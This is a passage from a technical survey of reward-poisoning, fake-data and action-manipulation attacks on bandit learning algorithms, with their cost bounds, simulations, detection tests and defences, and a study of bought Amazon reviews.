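105.6 × (1 + 0.1 + 4 × 0.0519) = 116.2 + 21.9 = 138.1

The learner therefore picks the better arm at most about 106 times and the worse arm in the remaining 99,894 rounds, losing 1 each time on average. The attacker changes the scores by at most about 138 in total, or 0.0014 per round, and causes a loss more than 700 times as large. Running the learner 100,000 times longer, for 10 billion rounds, only raises the bound on the total change to about 262.

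A larger margin makes each change bigger but reduces the number of picks. With Δ₀ = 1, the same formulas give about 3 picks and a total change of 8.7. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who knows T in advance should choose a margin of the order of σ√(log T), which makes the total change of the order of Kσ√(log T). The part of that total that comes from the gaps then no longer grows with T.

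Their simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, with a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards and noise of 0.1, epsilon-greedy picked the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Under attack, it picked the better arm 6 times, about as often as its first try of that arm and random exploration would produce. Over 10 million rounds, UCB picked the target in all but 2 rounds under attack and in 156 rounds without it. Against UCB, the attacker made a large change to the rewards near the beginning, and the total change grew slowly after that.

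### Fewer picks and larger changes

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could also get by with a cost of order √(log T). Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, shows that this is possible. An earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, explains the idea with a simple estimate. Suppose UCB picks the better arm N times in T rounds. To keep it from returning, the attacker has to cancel both the gap g and the arm's bonus. Across N picks, this costs about

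N · (g + 3σ√(ln T / N)) = Ng + 3σ√(N ln T)

Both terms grow with N, so the attacker needs the smallest total change when it alters the score once, by a large amount. With a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the estimated total is 2.0 for one pick and 110 for a hundred picks.

If T is known, the attacker can push the arm's average so low at the first pick that its bonus never makes up the difference. If T is unknown, no fixed reduction is enough, because ln t keeps growing. Zuo therefore increases the margin exponentially. After the learner has picked an arm n times, its reported average is at most

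m* − 2β(n*) − 3σeⁿ

where e is about 2.718. The arm's bonus is 3σ√(ln t / n), so the margin alone keeps the learner away until ln t exceeds n · e²ⁿ. With one pick that happens after about 1,600 rounds, and with two picks only after more than 10⁴⁷. In general, the learner picks each arm other than the target only about log log T times, and the total cost is of the order of Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, leaving out log log factors.

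Zuo also attacks Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average reward, then picks the arm with the highest number. The distribution narrows as the learner tries the arm more often. An exponentially growing margin works here too, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order √(log T).

The table gives the total changes Zuo measured over a million rounds with two arms. The earlier attack is by Jun and colleagues.

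| Noise σ | Gap | Earlier attack on UCB | New attack on UCB | New attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

Under the new attack, no run picked the better arm more than twice. The 2.4 in the first row is roughly the size of one change. With δ = 0.05, the attacker has to cancel the gap of 1, allow 0.62 for uncertainty and add a margin of 0.82, a total of 2.44. The new attack reduces total corruption the most when noise is low. It also produces a very conspicuous reward, since lowering a reward by 2.44 puts it about 24 standard deviations below the arm's average. The earlier attack makes many smaller changes, but at about ten standard deviations each, they would almost certainly be noticed too.

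### The least an attacker has to spend

Zuo proves that no attacker can do much better against UCB. With two arms, normally distributed rewards and a sufficiently large T, an attacker who spends less than

g + 0.22σ√(ln T) − 1

fails with probability 0.9, in the sense that UCB picks the better arm in more than one round in 26. The proof looks at the last round in which the learner picks the target. The better arm's average plus its bonus must lie below the target's at that point, and the simple estimate above shows how much that costs. The result describes how the cost grows rather than its exact size. For the example with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives less than 0.1, far below the 2 or so that the estimate suggests. A similar bound of order √(log T) holds for Thompson sampling.

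Attacking epsilon-greedy requires a larger total change to the rewards than attacking UCB. If the learner explores with probability 2c/t and the attacker's changes total no more than cg ln T/6, then with probability 0.8 the learner still picks the better arm in over a quarter of rounds. Random exploration tries the better arm about c ln T times, whatever its reported average. Each try adds a genuine reward that exceeds the target's average by about g, and the attacker has to cancel this excess nearly every time. One huge early change can keep UCB away from an arm, but it cannot stop epsilon-greedy from drawing that arm at random. As T grows from 100,000 to 10 billion, log T doubles while √(log T) rises by 41 per cent.

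Attacks on UCB that need only a small total change also depend on there being no limit on how far each reward can be changed. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, 2021) proves that when rewards must stay within fixed limits, an attacker needs a total change of order log T to make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T.

### Attacking an unknown algorithm

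The attacks by Jun and colleagues and by Zuo depend on which algorithm the learner uses. Liu and Shroff designed one that doesn't, called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation). The attacker keeps an average of each arm's genuine rewards, written aᵢ for arm i and a* for the target. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker lowers its reward by

max(0, aᵢ − a* + β(nᵢ) + β(n*))

The reduction is a cautious estimate of the gap, erring on the high side. With a true gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, it is typically about 1.62 after one reward from each arm and 1.11 after 100 from each. It is almost never smaller than the gap, so the target looks best to any learner.

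The theorem covers every algorithm whose regret, with high probability, grows with log T. The attack makes the learner pick the target in T − o(T) rounds while changing the rewards by a total of at most order log T. One step of the proof is weak, because it applies the algorithm's regret guarantee to the altered rewards, and such guarantees normally assume that each arm's average reward is fixed. Under ACE, the averages drift as the estimates improve, and the target's lead shrinks. This could matter for some algorithms, though the attack worked on all three that Liu and Shroff simulated.

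Those simulations ran for 100,000 rounds with two arms and σ = 0.1. Against epsilon-greedy, ACE required slightly more total corruption than the attack by Jun and colleagues, which was designed for that algorithm. Against UCB it required much more. UCB often returns to arms that look nearly as good as the best one, and ACE makes the better arm look only slightly worse than the target. An attacker who knows the learner uses UCB can predict its exploration bonus and make the arm look bad enough to keep the learner away. Knowing that the learner uses epsilon-greedy helps less, because random exploration continues whatever the attacker does.

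### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

Exp3, one of the algorithms in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, chooses arms at random, with probabilities that depend on past scores, and keeps its regret low even when an opponent chooses the rewards. Ma and Zhou (2023) show in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that this guarantee helps the attacker in the same way, although it might seem to protect Exp3 against falsified scores.

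Losses lie between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The analysis covers any algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than Tᵃ for some a with 1/2 ≤ a < 1. For Exp3, a is 1/2. Such algorithms are called no-regret because their average regret per round falls towards zero.

The attacker decides in advance what loss to report for every arm in every round. The learner receives only the loss of the arm it picks, so it cannot tell the planned losses from those of a real environment. The algorithm's guarantee therefore applies to the planned losses rather than the genuine ones.

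Suppose the target's true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. The attacker reports the target's losses truthfully and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each time the learner picks another arm, its apparent regret rises by at least ρ. Because the total apparent regret is at most of order Tᵃ, the learner can pick other arms only about Tᵃ/ρ times. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 each time, so the attack cost is also at most about Tᵃ/ρ. Ma and Zhou point out that an algorithm with a better regret rate can be attacked with less total change to the losses.

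They tested this on Exp3 with a target arm whose loss was always 0.5 and another arm whose loss was always 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 picked the target 1.5 per cent of the time without an attack and 98.5 per cent of the time under attack. The changes totalled 14,500, or about 0.01 per round. That total is far more than the 138 in the UCB example, partly because Exp3 explores much more.

The attack is harder if the target's genuine loss is always 1, because reporting a loss of 1 for the other arms only produces a tie. The attacker then has to improve the target's scores as well, which means paying in almost every round. The cost can still grow more slowly than T if these improvements shrink over time. Against an algorithm with a = 1/2, the attacker reports a target loss of at most

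1 − t^(−1/4)

in round t. The improvement is at most 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. Smaller improvements would be cheaper individually, but the learner would pick the other arms more often, and this rate balances the two costs. The total is of order T^(3/4), or T^((1+a)/2) in general. With a target loss of 1 and another arm whose loss was 0, Exp3 picked the target in 92.4 per cent of a million rounds, and the average change was 0.11 per round.

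Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. If an attack succeeds against every algorithm with regret of order Tᵃ, then for at least one of those algorithms there is a problem in which the attack's total cost is at least of order Tᵃ. Their own attack matches this bound when the target's loss stays clearly below 1. For targets with losses close to 1, it isn't known whether a lower-cost attack exists.

### Why low regret does not protect the learner

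A learner can satisfy a no-regret guarantee and still always pick the target. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products with equal click rates. A fair recommender would show both equally often, but showing only one causes no regret, so its seller can try to monopolise the display without violating any limit on regret. This is also possible when the target is slightly worse. If one arm's loss is always 0.99 and the target's is always 1, picking the target in all 10,000 rounds causes a regret of only 100. That equals √T, where T is the number of rounds, and algorithms such as Exp3 permit regret to grow at this rate.

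Even a robust algorithm that restores low regret may therefore keep choosing the target. Ma and Zhou tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to withstand corruption up to a fixed budget, on the problem with losses of 0.5 and 0. With an assumed budget of √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, it picked the target 98.3 per cent of the time. With an assumed budget of T^0.9, or about 250,000, it still picked the target 63.2 per cent of the time, though the attacker had to corrupt the losses by a total of 368,000. The attack exceeded the assumed budget in both cases, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee.

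More exploration forces an attacker to corrupt the feedback more, but it also lowers the learner's reward when nobody attacks. Suppose epsilon-greedy explores in a constant 10 per cent of rounds. With two arms, a gap of 1 between their mean rewards and 100,000 rounds, it picks each arm at random about 5,000 times. An attacker has to cancel the better arm's lead in about 5,000 rounds, which takes a total corruption of about 5,000. Without an attacker, the learner picks the worse arm about 5,000 times and loses about 5,000 in reward. Exploring with probability 1/t in round t reduces both totals to about 6.

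Other results derive a general limit from this trade-off. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* studies a continuous range of arms where neighbouring arms have similar rewards.

This 2023 paper proves that if an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R, a strong attacker with a budget of order R can, in some problem, make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T with probability at least one half. The result assumes that the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget. Zuo draws a similar conclusion for bandit algorithms in general from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022). A budget of order log T can therefore be enough to cause this growth in an algorithm whose regret is normally of order log T, and a budget of order √T in one whose regret is normally of order √T.

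A learner that assumes a limit C on the corruption can do better, as long as the limit holds. The algorithm in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* keeps its regret to order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features describing each arm. The guarantee includes the dC term even if nobody attacks, and once the corruption exceeds C, regret can again grow in proportion to T.

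## Attackers with limited access: fake records, valid scores and the risk of detection

An attacker must control the channel between the learner and its environment to rewrite any score as it arrives. A seller on a shopping site rarely has that control but can open fake accounts and submit ratings. Each score must be a valid value, such as click or no click, or one to five stars, so the seller can't make the single huge change that works best against UCB. The seller may also have to act before the learner starts, without seeing what it chooses, or without being detected.

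### Planting records before the learner starts

*Beyond Reward Suppression* works out the smallest set of fake records an attacker needs to plant in a learner's starting log. Every fake record must have a valid score.

Suppose the shop starts UCB with a short genuine log and expects a million rounds in all. The attacker wants the shop to show every visitor banner C instead of A or B, whose true click rates are 10 and 8 per cent. Suppose first that no real visitor clicks on C, so its true average equals the lowest valid score. The attacker can plant fake clicks for C (promotion), fake non-clicks for A and B (suppression), or both.

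Promotion alone requires many fake clicks because genuine feedback dilutes them. To stay ahead of A's 10 per cent for a million rounds, C needs more than 100,000 fake clicks, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the run. Suppression alone fails because it can push the averages of A and B down to 0, but C's average is also 0, so UCB shows all three about equally often.

The two work much better together. Let ρ be the height above the lowest valid score at which the attacker wants to hold C's average until the end of the run. By then, C has collected nearly T genuine zeros. With n fake clicks its average is about nR/T, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest valid scores (1 for clicks). Holding the average at ρ therefore takes about

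Tρ/R

fake clicks.

A and B need enough fake non-clicks to bring their averages close to 0. UCB's exploration bonus for each of them, 3σ√(ln T / n) with n records, also has to fit below ρ. Each competitor therefore needs at least 9σ² ln T / ρ² records, and the K − 1 competitors together need about

9σ²(K − 1) ln T / ρ²

Raising ρ by 1 per cent makes promotion 1 per cent dearer and suppression about 2 per cent cheaper. At the cheapest ρ the two effects cancel, which means that promotion costs twice as much as suppression and takes two thirds of the total. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

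ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) ln T / T)^(1/3)

and a total cost of

3 · (9σ²(K − 1)T² ln T / 4R²)^(1/3)

which grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

For the shop, with σ = 0.5, the attacker needs the fewest fake records when ρ is about 0.05. The attacker then plants 50,000 clicks for C and 12,500 non-clicks for each of A and B. These make up 7.5 per cent of all the records the learner receives, so the number of fake records is not small here, even though it grows sublinearly. Over 100 million rounds, the attack needs about 1.8 million fake records, or 1.8 per cent.

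*Beyond Reward Suppression* also proves that when the target's average is close enough to the lowest score and the genuine log is short, any attack that makes UCB choose the target in every round needs almost this many records, with high probability. An attack that uses only this many must assign close to two thirds of them to the target.

### When the target is better than the worst possible score

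Genuine clicks on C reduce the number of fake records the attacker needs. If C's true click rate is 2 per cent, the attacker has to fake only the remaining 3 percentage points of ρ. The table gives the approximate number of fake records for a million rounds, assuming the attacker knows C's true rate.

| C's true click rate | Fake clicks for C | Fake non-clicks for A and B together |
|---|---|---|
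| 0 per cent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 per cent | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 per cent | almost none | 25,000 |

At 5 per cent, the attacker does not need to promote C, and the number of fake records required is of the order of K log T. A run of 100 million rounds then requires about 33,000 fake records, only a third more than a run of one million. The threshold ρ between the two cases falls as the run gets longer, so in a long enough run, any target with a fixed average above the lowest score can be attacked with relatively few fake records.

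The attacker has to know C's click rate, however, and the proposed attack relies on a cautious estimate from the genuine log. With ten arms and five genuine observations per arm, the safety margin in that estimate is about 2, although click rates only range from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore has to assume that C's click rate is 0 and inject more fake records.

The earlier finding that promotion is wasteful when the attacker can change scores during operation assumes that the attacker can make A look worse than C, so it does not conflict with this result. An attacker who can report any number can always do that, but one who can only report clicks cannot push A's score below 0. Timing matters less than how far C lies above the lowest score, because if the gap is large, suppression alone is enough even with planted records. Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 had the same difficulty when the target's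 loss was always the maximum, and it too had to improve the target's scores.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* constructs an attack on Thompson sampling that leads to the same two-to-one split. Epsilon-greedy leads to an even split. It keeps trying every arm at random however many records the arm has, so the attacker's fake non-clicks only have to outweigh the genuine rewards from those tries. The number of fake records needed scales as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², and the total is of the order of √(TK log T) for the usual exploration schedule. With ten arms and a million rounds, the formulas give roughly 31,000 fake records for epsilon-greedy and 124,000 for UCB. The epsilon-greedy result assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log. Against an attacker who changes scores during operation, epsilon-greedy was harder to steer than UCB.

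### Tests on film ratings

The experiments in *Beyond Reward Suppression* used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Ratings of four stars or more counted as 1 and all others as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6 per cent. Its competitors were the most-rated films. Each film started with five genuine ratings, and simulated users then rated whatever UCB recommended.

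After the attack, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round of every run, for all the run lengths and numbers of films tested. As runs got longer, the attack's cost approached the formula's prediction, and the target's share of that cost approached two thirds.

The comparison attacker works while UCB is running and reports a 0 whenever it recommends a film other than *Glitter*. This attacker has far more access, but over a million rounds with ten films, UCB still recommended other films nearly half the time. A rough calculation explains why. With half a million ratings, *Glitter* has an average of 0.016 and a bonus of 0.008. A film with only zeros drops below the sum of the two after about 52,000 recommendations, so nine such films take up 47 per cent of the run.

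These results depend on the learner treating every record in its log as genuine, and on the log containing few genuine records. More genuine records make the averages harder to shift but also shrink the exploration bonuses that the attacker has to overcome, so it isn't clear whether the attack would need more or less corruption.

### Adding fake records during operation

A seller who can keep submitting reviews can choose when to act. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, study an attacker who can add valid records for any arm at any time but cannot touch genuine ones. Their attack relies on how UCB treats an arm that has many records and a low average. If an arm has n records and its average lies far enough below the target's, then with high probability UCB leaves it alone until about round

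e^(nd²)

The attacker chooses d, and the required distance is 3σd plus an allowance for uncertainty about the target. With d = 0.2, an arm with 346 records goes unused for about a million rounds.

The attacker therefore waits until the learner has picked a competitor 346 times, then adds records with the lowest score, zero. If the competitor's average is 0.8 and the attacker needs to lower it to 0.2, this takes 346 × 0.6/0.2 = 1,038 fake records. If a poorer target means the average has to fall to 0.1, it takes 2,422. The closer the average gets to zero, the less each added record lowers it. As long as the required average is far enough above zero, the total number of fake records grows only with log T, the same order as for planted records.

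The theorem's formal condition is too strict for clicks. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and the settings above, it requires the lowest valid score to be more than 5 points below the target's true average, but the scale is only 1 point long. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough: there must be room below the target at injection, when the learner has many records and less uncertainty.

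A sudden run of a thousand bad reviews might attract attention, so they also designed a version that adds a few at a time, with waits short enough that the learner doesn't return to the arm between batches. They tested both versions on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular film as the target and batches of at most ten records. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68 per cent of the time under either version, but only 0.02 per cent of the time when they added the same fake records at random times. Most randomly timed records probably came too late, since a thousand zeros hardly change an average based on hundreds of thousands of genuine ratings.

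Genuine ratings can also undo the attack if they keep arriving for films that the learner has stopped recommending. In the model, people only rate what the learner shows them, but customers on a real site also find products through friends or advertisements. Zeng and colleagues point out that if ratings from these customers arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake records may have to grow in proportion to T. An attack on a little-known competitor is therefore more plausible than one on a product that people seek out anyway.

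### Attacking without seeing the learner's choices

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who never learns which arm the learner picks. This attacker can set the scores that all arms would give in a round, within the valid range from 0 to 1, and pays for every round in which they change any score. The attack has three phases:

1. Every arm scores 0.
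2. The target scores 1 and every other arm scores 0.
3. The attacker stops, and all scores are genuine.

The first phase makes all arms look equally bad, so the learner tries them about equally often and collects many zeros from the good arms. If the attacker promoted the target arm from the start, the learner would soon stop trying the others, and a few genuine scores later could restore their averages.

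In one simulation, the better arm had a true average of 0.9 and the target 0.8, and UCB ran for 50,000 rounds. The first phase of the attack lasted 34 rounds and left each arm with about 17 zeros. In the second phase, which lasted 66 rounds, the target collected about 66 ones, bringing its observed average to 66/83, or 0.80. This equalled its true average, so genuine scores kept it there. The better arm had an observed average of 0 and, in this version of UCB, a bonus of √(ln 50,000 / 17), also about 0.80. The target's own small bonus kept it just ahead, and UCB almost never picked the better arm in the 49,900 rounds after the attack. Thompson sampling also needed 100 corrupted rounds, and epsilon-greedy needed 300.

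For UCB, the attacker corrupts on the order of K log T / μ² rounds, where μ is the target's average score. This number becomes very large when μ is close to the lowest score, and the formula gives no finite value at μ = 0. The attacker needs μ to set the length of the phases but can estimate it from the genuine scores during the first phase.

Xu and colleagues prove a wider result for algorithms that choose arms using only each arm's average and number of picks, under mild conditions on how they use them. For every such algorithm that normally has low regret, there is a problem in which corrupting a sublinear number of rounds can cause regret proportional to T. Exp3 falls outside this class, and they describe it as robust in their setting. Ma and Zhou's successful attack on Exp3 does not contradict this, because it plans false losses for the other arms in every round. It therefore counts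 here as corrupting all T rounds, although few of the false losses reach Exp3.

### Swapping the learner's choices

An attacker who cannot falsify scores may be able to change which arm is pulled. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker replaces the learner's chosen arm with another. The learner receives a genuine score from the second arm but records it for the first. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of swaps.

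Suppose the attacker wants the shop to settle on banner B. Whenever UCB picks A, the attacker displays C instead, so A appears to have C's click rate of 5 per cent and B looks best at 8 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which arm is worst can estimate it from the scores. Liu and Lai's attack swaps in the arm that looks worst after allowing for uncertainty. They prove that the number of swaps grows only with log T if the target is not the worst arm. In simulations with ten arms and ten million rounds, the attack steered UCB to the second-worst arm.

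The same method cannot steer the shop to C, because no banner is worse than C and a swap can only make A look equal to it. Liu and Lai prove that if the number of swaps grows only with log T, the learner still picks the other arms at least on the order of T^α times, for any α below 9/(64K). This bound is weak, since with ten arms T^α is only about 1.2 after a million rounds. The theorem therefore rules out limiting the other arms to order log T picks with that many swaps, but it doesn't show that the learner picks them often.

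If the number of swaps has a known upper limit A, a learner can limit the damage by trying every arm 2A times at the start and adding a larger allowance for uncertainty afterwards. With ten arms and a limit of 3,000 swaps, this takes 60,000 initial rounds. In ten million rounds of simulation, the protected algorithm did almost as well under attack as ordinary UCB did when there was no attack.

### Staying below a detection threshold

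*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for sudden changes in an arm's average score. After an arm's nth score, the learner computes an interval that extends β(n) on each side of the arm's average so far, where β(n) is the confidence term from the attacks on UCB. If all the scores come from one distribution, the true average almost certainly lies inside all of these intervals, so the learner raises an alarm when they no longer share a point. The chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

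With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a first score of 1 gives an interval from 0.69 to 1.31. If the average after 100 scores is 0.5, the new interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. The two intervals don't overlap, so the alarm goes off. An attack that leaves the first score unchanged and sharply lowers the rest is therefore easy to detect. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually caught the 2018 attack on UCB.

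A careful attacker can still succeed in some cases. Wang and colleagues prove that success against UCB and epsilon-greedy depends on the first score from the first arm tried. If that score exceeds the target arm's true average by more than β(1), any attack that avoids the alarm will almost certainly fail or need to change the scores by a total proportional to T. If the difference is smaller than β(1), their attack succeeds with high probability and changes the scores by a total of order log T.

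The other arms don't matter because the attacker can lower their scores by a constant amount from the first try onwards. Those scores remain consistent with one another, so the test detects nothing unusual. The attacker doesn't know how much to subtract from the first score of all, because there is nothing to compare it with. An attacker who already knew the averages could use a constant reduction there too, and the test would offer no protection.

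The guarantee also does not hold for clicks. With three banners, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.6, and no score between 0 and 1 can exceed the target's average by that much. The test can still catch crude injections. In the earlier example, the competitor's average is 0.8 after 346 genuine scores and falls to 0.2 once 1,038 fake zeros are added. With ten arms, the corresponding intervals are 0.64 to 0.96 and 0.11 to 0.29, which do not overlap, so the test detects the attack.

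Promoting a film with planted scores has a similar weakness. Keeping a nearly worthless film on top of ten films for a million rounds takes about 82,000 perfect scores, so its average starts near 1 and falls as genuine ratings arrive. By the same formula, the alarm would go off after roughly 2,300 genuine ratings. The fake zeros for its competitors would not set it off, because the intervals around the first five genuine ratings are extremely wide. An attacker could make the target's average fall less by planting lower scores, but would then need more of them. A film that had gone out of fashion could also trigger the alarm.

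### Bought reviews on Amazon

Sellers buy feedback on a large scale. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, and identified about 1,500 of them between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day in 2020, about 23 groups were active, with around 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged about $6.

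The reviews were hard to tell from honest ones. The reviewers had American accounts with a history of reviews, and Amazon marked their purchases as verified because they had bought the product. Sellers usually asked them to wait ten days before posting and encouraged long reviews with photographs.

He and colleagues also calculate that a fake review costs the seller about $19 for a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. This is mainly the cost of making the product plus fees and tax, and the seller recovers it with two or three extra sales. A fake negative review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, because the rival receives the money for the product. The benefit would also be spread over all the other sellers. They conclude that fake negative reviews are unlikely in this market.

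*Beyond Reward Suppression* gives a different reason to prefer promotion. All records cost the same there, and the target's low average makes promotion necessary. The products in the Amazon study mostly had good ratings already, with a mean of 4.4 stars, so they weren't close to the lowest score. If these prices were added to the model for UCB, an attacker whose target is at the bottom would still spend two thirds of the money on promotion, but would get almost three positive records for every negative one instead of two.

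In the first two weeks of a campaign, weekly average ratings rose by about 0.11 stars and the weekly number of reviews by more than half. The products also moved about a third closer to the top of Amazon's search results. Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these changes cannot all be attributed to the fake reviews. To isolate the effect on sales, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved much like other sellers who bought reviews, but got less of the boost. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews had increased sales.

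The study does not establish that fake reviews influenced a learning algorithm. Shoppers read the ratings themselves, so sales could have risen even if Amazon's ranking ignored them. The researchers could see a product's position in the search results but not how Amazon calculated it. The paid reviewers also found the product by searching for keywords and then bought it, so any effect on the ranking could have come from their purchases rather than their ratings.

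Amazon eventually removed about 43 per cent of the reviews of these products, mostly five-star ones. It removed them more than 100 days late on average, whereas the rise in ratings lasted only two to four weeks. A learner that updated on each new rating would have acted on most of the false ones long before Amazon deleted them.

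## When an attack cannot succeed: shared structure among options and states

The attacks on bandit algorithms that need little corruption work because an attacker can lower one option's scores without changing the learner's estimates for the others. Many systems, however, predict scores from features that the options share, such as a banner's colours or a film's genre, so that they can estimate scores for options they have hardly tried. Each score then affects the predictions for every option with related features, including the target. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) prove in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that this can stop even a strong attacker from promoting some targets with little corruption.

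### Three banners and two features

Suppose the shop describes each banner by its warmth, from −1 for cold colours to 1 for warm ones, and by its size. It assumes that the average profit per visitor, in pence, is

w × warmth + s × size

and learns the weights w and s from its scores. Both are truly 1. The table uses the features and true weights from an example by Wang and colleagues, and its last column shows the profits that one false pair of weights would produce.

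| Banner | Warmth | Size | True profit | Profit if w = −1 and s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Cold | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can promote the cold banner by reporting scores that fit the false weights. The attacker takes 4 pence off the warm banner's scores and 1 penny off the plain banner's, and leaves the cold banner's unchanged. The cold banner then looks best by a penny. The shop soon shows the others only rarely, so the attacker has few scores left to change.

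The same approach fails for the plain banner. Its profit equals s, so if the attacker leaves its scores alone, the shop learns that s is 1. The shop then predicts a profit of w + 2 for the warm banner and −w + 2 for the cold one. These predictions add up to 4 whatever w is, so the attacker can lower one only by raising the other by the same amount. At least one of them is therefore always 2 or more, which is higher than the plain banner's 1.

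The attacker can overcome this only by falsely lowering the plain banner's own scores. With w = 0 and s = −0.1, the plain banner appears to lose 0.1 pence per visitor and the other two 0.2 pence each, so the plain banner looks best. But the shop then shows it to nearly everyone, so the attacker has to take 1.1 pence off nearly every score. Over a million visitors, the total is about 1.1 million pence, and it grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

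Wang and colleagues prove that the attack cannot succeed against LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits the weights to all past scores and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than T could make LinUCB show the plain banner in nearly every round. The genuine scores from those rounds would outweigh the false ones, and the estimate of s would approach 1. LinUCB would then predict about 2 or more for the warm or the cold banner and switch to it, so it could not keep showing the plain banner in nearly every round.

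### The test for a linear problem

To promote a target cheaply, the attacker needs false weights that keep the target's average score unchanged and put every other option below it. Let x be the target's list of features, xᵢ the list for another option i, θ* the true weights and θ the false ones. The product x · θ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The test looks for the θ with the largest lead ε that satisfies three conditions:

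- x · θ = x · θ*
- x · θ ≥ xᵢ · θ + ε for every other option i
- the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) stays within a fixed limit

The target is attackable if and only if the largest ε is above zero. Standard optimisation software can find it quickly.

The third condition keeps the false scores on the same scale as the true ones. If the limit is √2, the length of the true weights, the cold banner's largest possible lead is 1.2, which the attacker gets with w = −1.4 and s = −0.2. The plain banner always trails by at least a penny. The limit can also decide the outcome by itself. If the shop dropped the cold banner, an attacker without the limit could use w = −2 and s = 1, which would put the warm banner at 0 and the plain one at 1. Those weights have a length of √5, so they exceed the limit of √2. With s = 1, the limit lets w fall only to −1, where the two banners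 tie.

Apart from this limit, the condition has a simple geometric form, with each option's features plotted as a point. The attacker cannot promote a target that has a positive average score with only a little corruption if some weighted average of the other points lies in the same direction from the origin as the target and at least as far out. For example, the midpoint between the warm and cold banners is (0, 2), twice the plain banner's (0, 1), so its score is twice the plain banner's for any weights. No average of the plain and warm banners lies in the cold banner's direction, because neither has negative warmth.

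Independent arms are the special case in which each arm has its own feature, and therefore its own weight. Wang and colleagues also point out that a learner can use features and still be easy to attack. If the shop describes its visitors by age and location but learns separate weights for each banner, a false score for one banner does not affect the others.

### Attacking without knowing the weights

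The test depends on the true weights only through the target's true average score, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate that score instead. Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage attack.

During the first stage, the attacker alters the scores of all options to fit weights that make the target look as good as possible. For the cold banner and a limit of √2, these weights are w = −1 and s = 1, which give it an apparent profit of 3 pence and the others 1 penny each. The shop mostly shows the cold banner, and the attacker records its genuine scores. The attacker then runs the test with the estimated average and gives up if no positive lead exists. If the first stage is too short, the attacker can give up on an attack that would have succeeded or continue with one that cannot.

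In the second stage, the attacker alters the other options' scores to fit the false weights from the test and leaves the target's scores alone, except the first time the learner picks the target. The attacker then reports a score that cancels all the false ones from the first stage. If the shop showed the cold banner 90 times at 3 pence instead of 1, that score has to be 1 − 90 × 2 = −179 pence. A learner that checked its scores for sudden changes would have a good chance of noticing, and Wang and colleagues leave the attack on such a learner to future work.

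Against LinUCB, the total change is at most of the order of T^(3/4) if the first stage lasts about √T rounds. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate some corruption, it is at most of the order of T^(4/5). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 1,000 and about 1,600. With independent arms, the total grows only with log T. However, nobody has shown that T^(3/4) is the least an attacker needs here.

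In simulations with 30 options, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the attack steered both algorithms to the target. The total corruption rose steeply in the first stage and slowly after that. Robust Phase Elimination took more corruption to steer than the other algorithm and picked the target less often. However, Wang and colleagues drew random problems until they got an attackable one, so the simulations don't show how common unattackable targets are.

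### An unattackable target in an unsafe system

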